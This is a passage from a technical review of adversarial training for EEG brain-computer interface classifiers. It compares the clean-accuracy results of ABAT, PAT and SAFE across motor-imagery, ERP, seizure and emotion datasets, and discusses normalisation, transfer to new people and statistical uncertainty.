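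On the ERP data, training on attacked trials raised accuracy by 2.0 points with standard normalisation but gave no gain with batch-specific normalisation. Batch-specific normalisation without attacks was 2.0 points more accurate than standard normalisation with them. Here the attacks seem to have made up for a weakness in the baseline that a different normalisation layer could fix more completely.

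### Tests from other laboratories

Two 2026 studies by other researchers used the same four-class dataset, but neither repeated ABAT. Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, converted the signals into images of their frequencies over time and tested four networks under FGSM attacks. Their own network scored 88.21% on clean data and 73.02% after an attack. In a further test with attack budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, however, it scored between 99.94% and 100%. Higher accuracy under attack than on clean data may be a sign of label leaking. They used no alignment and list adversarial training as future work, so their results have little bearing on whether it can improve clean accuracy.

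Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, studied whether making EEG networks smaller changes how easily an attacker can fool them. They did not train on adversarial examples, but their ordinary EEGNet offers a comparison for ABAT. It reached 57.39% on clean trials, close to the 60.78% of Chen and colleagues' unaligned network, so ABAT's starting point does not look unusually weak. PGD with a budget ε of only 0.005 on standardised signals reduced EEGNet's accuracy to 22.83%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. ShallowConvNet, another small network, had almost the same clean accuracy but still scored 42.39% under the same attack. The same ε can therefore harm one EEG network much more than another, and the best ε for adversarial training may also differ between networks. Rehman and Shafique used a fifth of the first day's trials for validation and kept the second day's for testing,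 a split that would also allow ε to be chosen fairly for ABAT.

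## EEG experiments: transfer to new people and mental states

ABAT's main tests used new recordings from people whose signals were already in the training data. Classifying signals from a new person is harder. *Cross-variability decoding for motor imagery EEG signals* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of this kind of problem. In a cross-session test, researchers train a classifier on one of a person's recordings and test it on another. In a cross-subject test, they train it on some people and test it on someone else. Of the 80 studies, 46 looked only at new people, 13 only at new sessions, and 16 at both.

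Cross-subject studies also differ in whether they let the classifier use labelled trials from the new person, called calibration data. The person's mental state can change too, for instance when they try to use a BCI while listening to a conversation.

It isn't obvious that training on attacked inputs should help with any of this. If better contact with the scalp doubles every reading, a typical reading moves by a standard deviation, which is over 30 times the budget of 0.03 that the studies below use. Training against such small attacks can't prepare a network for a shift of that size. It might still help indirectly, by making the network rely on features that vary less between people. AdvProp may have worked in a similar way on corrupted photographs, where it improved accuracy far more than its small attacks would suggest.

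### A change of mental workload

Xu, Wu and Li (2020), in *The Study of Influence of Sound on Visual ERP-Based Brain Computer Interface*, measured how a change in workload affects an ordinary classifier. Ten volunteers watched 12 pictures of a robot arm flash one at a time and concentrated on one of them. In two of the three tasks they also listened to a story, at half or normal speed, and silently counted how often they heard the word "de". They then rated the effort on a questionnaire, and each person's ratings were used to classify the tasks as low, medium or high workload for that person.

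A classifier trained and tested at low workload found the right picture in 90.8% of trials, but the same classifier found it in only 76.4% at high workload. Part of the drop is unrelated to transfer, because the brain's response to the picture is weaker when the person is busy with something else. When Xu and colleagues trained the classifier at high workload and tested it at low workload, where the response is strong, it scored 85.4%. That is only 5.4 points below the classifier trained at low workload, which suggests that the mismatch between training and test workloads accounts for less than half of the 14.4-point drop. A better training method might recover the accuracy lost to the mismatch, but probably not much of the rest.

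Three of the same researchers later worked on one of the first EEG studies to use adversarial examples to improve accuracy. In *Improving Cross-State and Cross-Subject Visual ERP-Based BCI With Temporal Modeling*, Ni, Xu and colleagues (2022) used recordings from 15 people under three auditory workloads and changed both the network and the training.

Ni and colleagues built a network that predicts which flash was the target from all the responses in one round of flashes, whereas many ERP classifiers judge each response separately. The network is recurrent, so it processes a signal step by step and carries information forward, and its recurrent layers are arranged in a hierarchy to handle long signals. They also trained it on adversarial examples, made with what they call dynamic perturbations, to improve accuracy when data is limited. They mention no test of robustness in the abstract.

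According to the abstract, the hierarchical network beat the baselines in most conditions, including new people and new workloads. The abstract also includes an early report that adversarial training helped, but it lists this benefit separately and gives no figure for it. The network alone could explain a large improvement. In a task like Xu and colleagues', exactly one of the 12 pictures is the target. A network that compares all 12 responses can use that fact, while one that classifies each flash separately may find two targets or none.

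### Fine-tuning on the new person's trials

More detailed figures come from Chen, Jia and Wu (2024), in *Accurate, Robust and Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interface Decoding*, who describe a method that the revised version of the paper calls PAT. It starts from an EEGNet trained on other people and adapts it to the new person as follows:

1. Take the first 20% to 60% of the new person's trials, with their labels, as calibration data.
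2. Align these trials using their own average covariance.
3. Add a copy of each trial with its amplitude changed by 5%.
4. Attack all of these trials with PGD, at an L∞ budget of 0.03 standard deviations, and fine-tune the network on the results.

That is a lot of labelled data, with 115 to 346 trials on the four-class motor-imagery dataset and 32 to 96 on the two-class one. The new person's remaining trials are the test set. Chen and colleagues align them with the covariance of the calibration trials, because using the test trials' own covariance would leak information. This is stricter than ABAT, which aligned each new session with its own covariance, but it can't correct for a change in the signal after calibration.

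The experiments tested three ways of using other people's recordings without revealing private information. The recordings can be pooled to train one central model, so that the new person receives only the model. They can stay on separate machines and be used for federated learning, as in SAFE. Or the new person can receive the recordings themselves, after a perturbation has made it hard to learn whose they are.

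On the three motor-imagery datasets, an EEGNet trained only on the new person's trials averaged 55.7% on clean test trials, and one trained only on other people averaged 55.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a central model, which uses both, reached 66.3%. PAT raised this to 69.8%. With a federated model, it raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%. (All of these figures are averages over the different amounts of calibration data.)

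### How much the attacks add

PAT adds the attacks and the scaled copies to ordinary fine-tuning. The first version of the paper also gives results for ABAT in the same setting, where it amounts to PAT without the scaled copies. The table shows the central model's clean accuracy, with alignment used in every column.

| Motor-imagery data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With attacks | With attacks and scaled copies |
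|---|---|---|---|
| 4 classes, 9 people | 62.78% | 61.51% | 66.55% |
| 6 classes, 10 people | 59.18% | 62.86% | 64.94% |
| 2 classes, 14 people | 76.81% | 75.61% | 77.87% |
| Average | 66.26% | 66.66% | 69.79% |

The attacks alone account for 0.4 points of the 3.5-point gain. They raised accuracy by 3.7 points on the six-class data but lowered it by more than a point on each of the other two datasets. With a federated model, the attacks alone again lowered accuracy on the four-class and two-class data, by 2.0 and 1.3 points. Adding the scaled copies raised accuracy on these datasets to 3.6 and 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning.

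The gain is surprisingly large for a 5% change in amplitude. The copies double the number of training examples, so if the number of epochs stayed the same, the network had twice as many updates. Some of the gain may come from this longer training.

In the revised version, Chen and colleagues removed one part of PAT at a time. They report that alignment, scaling and adversarial training each contribute substantially, on clean trials as well as on attacked and noisy ones, but they show the results only as a plot. Their finding is compatible with the table if the attacks help more when the scaled copies are present. When every trial is attacked, a small calibration set might leave the network too little to learn from, and the copies could make up for that.

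PAT's attack budget may also have been too large. PAT always used 0.03 standard deviations, but ABAT had its best result on the four-class data at 0.01 and lost accuracy at larger budgets.

Results were different when the network could also train on other people's disguised recordings. Ordinary training on both sets of people reached 68.95%. Attacking the new person's trials raised this to 71.44%, and adding the scaled copies lowered it slightly, to 71.04%. The whole gain therefore came from the attacks, probably in part because the other people's trials were not attacked, so the loss still contained clean examples. In image studies, too, keeping clean examples in the loss usually protected clean accuracy.

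PAT takes 3.7 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning with one attack step, and 14.3 times as long with ten. EEGNet is so small that even the slower version took only 69 seconds on the dataset used for timing, so computation is much less of an obstacle than it is for images. The extra time could also be used to train several networks from different random seeds and combine them. Doing so added 1.4 points to ABAT and 1.7 to the full method with a central model, which is more than the attacks alone had added. The tables don't include a similar combination of ordinary networks.

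### Seizures and emotions

The revised paper adds two tasks, detecting seizures in the NICU dataset and recognising emotions in the SEED dataset. The figures are balanced accuracies on clean data.

| Use of other people's recordings | Seizures, ordinary → PAT | Emotions, ordinary → PAT |
|---|---|---|
| Central model | 84.96% → 86.76% | 60.98% → 62.04% |
| Federated model | 80.89% → 88.39% | 61.50% → 61.97% |
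| Disguised recordings | 83.94% → 87.27% | 62.22% → 61.15% |

PAT improved five of the six results. The largest gain was 7.5 points, for the federated model on seizures. This is partly due to a weak baseline, since ordinary fine-tuning did four points worse with the federated model than with the central one.

Chen and colleagues also compared PAT with methods that add other terms to the loss, such as a penalty for predictions split between classes. On seizures, the best of these methods reached 86.2%, 83.6% and 87.1% in the three settings. PAT beat them by half a point or less in two settings and by nearly five points in the federated one. On emotions, PAT was ahead by less than a point in the first two settings and behind by 1.5 points in the third. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the attacks from the effect of the scaled copies.

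### No labelled trials from the new person

SAFE, the federated method of Jia and colleagues, uses no calibration data. They left out one person at a time, trained on everyone else and tested on the person left out. The table gives balanced accuracy on clean trials. "Pooled" means ordinary training on everyone's recordings together. The third and fourth columns show existing federated methods, and the one in the fourth column trains on PGD attacks.

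| Data | Pooled, ordinary | Federated, ordinary | Federated, with attacks | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, 6 classes | 38.85% | 35.53% | 25.93% | 41.86% |
| Motor imagery, 4 classes | 50.84% | 43.20% | 43.73% | 53.47% |
| Motor imagery, 2 classes | 77.46% | 70.78% | 66.70% | 78.05% |
| ERP, healthy people | 80.77% | 77.15% | 79.28% | 81.62% |
| ERP, patients with ALS | 70.84% | 70.78% | 70.55% | 71.45% |

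SAFE beat ordinary pooled training on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, but its training on attacked trials doesn't seem to be the reason. In the two datasets where Jia and colleagues switched SAFE's parts on and off, the gain came from batch-specific normalisation, which on the six-class data did slightly better alone than the complete method. Domain-adversarial training, which uses no attacked inputs, did worse than ordinary pooled training on all five datasets.

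On the ERP data with standard normalisation, training on attacked trials raised accuracy by 2.0 points. Making small worst-case changes to the network's weights instead, which is a different form of regularisation, raised it by 3.0 points, and doing both raised it by 2.8. If attacked inputs help here by reducing overfitting, changing the weights appears to reduce it at least as well.

SAFE also needs some unlabelled trials from the new person, both for alignment and for batch-specific normalisation. Small batches can be unrepresentative. In the ERP data, one trial in six is a target, so if the trials come in random order, about 23% of batches of eight contain no target.

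### One person can change the average

SAFE's effect varied widely between people. On the four-class data, its average accuracy was 2.6 points higher than that of ordinary pooled training, but one of the nine people gained 20.6 points, from 42.4% to 63.0%, while the other eight gained an average of 0.4 points. On the two-class data, SAFE improved accuracy for seven of the 14 people and reduced it for the rest.

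Estimated roughly from these differences, the standard error of the mean gain is about 2.5 points on the four-class data, nearly as large as the gain itself. On the six-class data, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gain is 3.0. As with ABAT, repeating the training with new random seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

PAT's tables give no results for individuals. If its effects vary between people as much as SAFE's do, an average over the three motor-imagery datasets has a standard error of about one point. PAT's gain of 3.5 points would then be clearly real, and the 2.5 points from attacks with disguised recordings would probably be real, but the 0.4 points from attacks alone could easily be chance.

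The two papers are not independent. Xiaoqing Chen, Tianwang Jia and Dongrui Wu wrote both, and Chen and Wu also worked on ABAT. Both papers use EEGNet and the same three motor-imagery datasets, with 33 people in all, so a peculiarity of those recordings or of the group's usual settings would affect both. Ni and colleagues are a separate group and have published their code, so others could measure how much the attacks contribute to their network's accuracy.

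### Separate statistics for each person

AdvProp normalises clean and attacked images separately. The federated version of PAT computes separate normalisation statistics for each person during training and, like SAFE, for each batch at test time. Chen and colleagues think this helps the network learn what different people's signals have in common.

Their results are consistent with this, at least before fine-tuning. Without any labelled trials from the new person, the federated model scored 58.6% on clean motor-imagery trials, against 55.6% for the central one. Ordinary fine-tuning on calibration data reduced the difference to 0.7 points, presumably because the central model could then adapt to the new person too. On seizures, the federated model did worse after ordinary fine-tuning (see the table above).

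The effect under attack was much larger. With ordinary fine-tuning, the central model reached 29.5% accuracy on attacked motor-imagery trials and the federated model reached 39.7%, although neither had trained on attacked inputs. Some of this difference may come from federated learning, which averages networks trained on different people. SAFE's ablation is a better test because every version in it is federated. In that ablation, batch-specific normalisation raised clean accuracy by 6.7 points on the six-class data and 4.1 on the ERP data.

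These gains make sense without reference to attacks. People's signals differ in strength and in how they spread across the scalp, and alignment corrects these differences only on average and only at the input. Normalising each person's activations separately can correct some of the remaining differences deeper in the network. This argument resembles the mismatch hypothesis for AdvProp, but it may be sounder here because two people's brain signals differ by far more than a perturbation of 0.03 standard deviations.

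### Separate layers for attacked trials

No EEG study appears to have given attacked trials their own normalisation layers, so nobody knows whether AdvProp's main idea works on brain signals.

SAFE computes separate batch statistics for attacked training trials and clean test trials, but it applies the same affine parameters to both, and the network learns these on attacked trials. This could be one reason why adding attacks to SAFE's normalisation slightly lowered clean accuracy on both datasets, since the affine parameters mattered most for clean accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' image experiments.

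The missing experiment would be fairly simple. It would keep SAFE's batch statistics, train on both clean and attacked trials with a separate scale and shift for each, and use the clean trials' scale and shift at test time. Comparing this with a version that shares one scale and shift would show whether the separation matters, and replacing the attacks with random noise would show whether the attacks matter.

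PAT's version with disguised recordings would be poorly suited to a second set of layers. All its clean trials come from other people and all its attacked trials come from the new person, so the two sets would separate the people as well as the attacks. The test trials are clean and come from the new person, so they would match neither set. Attacking only some of each person's trials would avoid the problem.

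The image results support conflicting predictions for EEGNet. AdvProp's total gain was largest for the biggest networks, which suggests that a network as small as EEGNet would benefit little. But the second set of layers helped clean accuracy more in small EfficientNets than in large ones, so EEGNet may be among the networks that most need those layers when training on attacked inputs.
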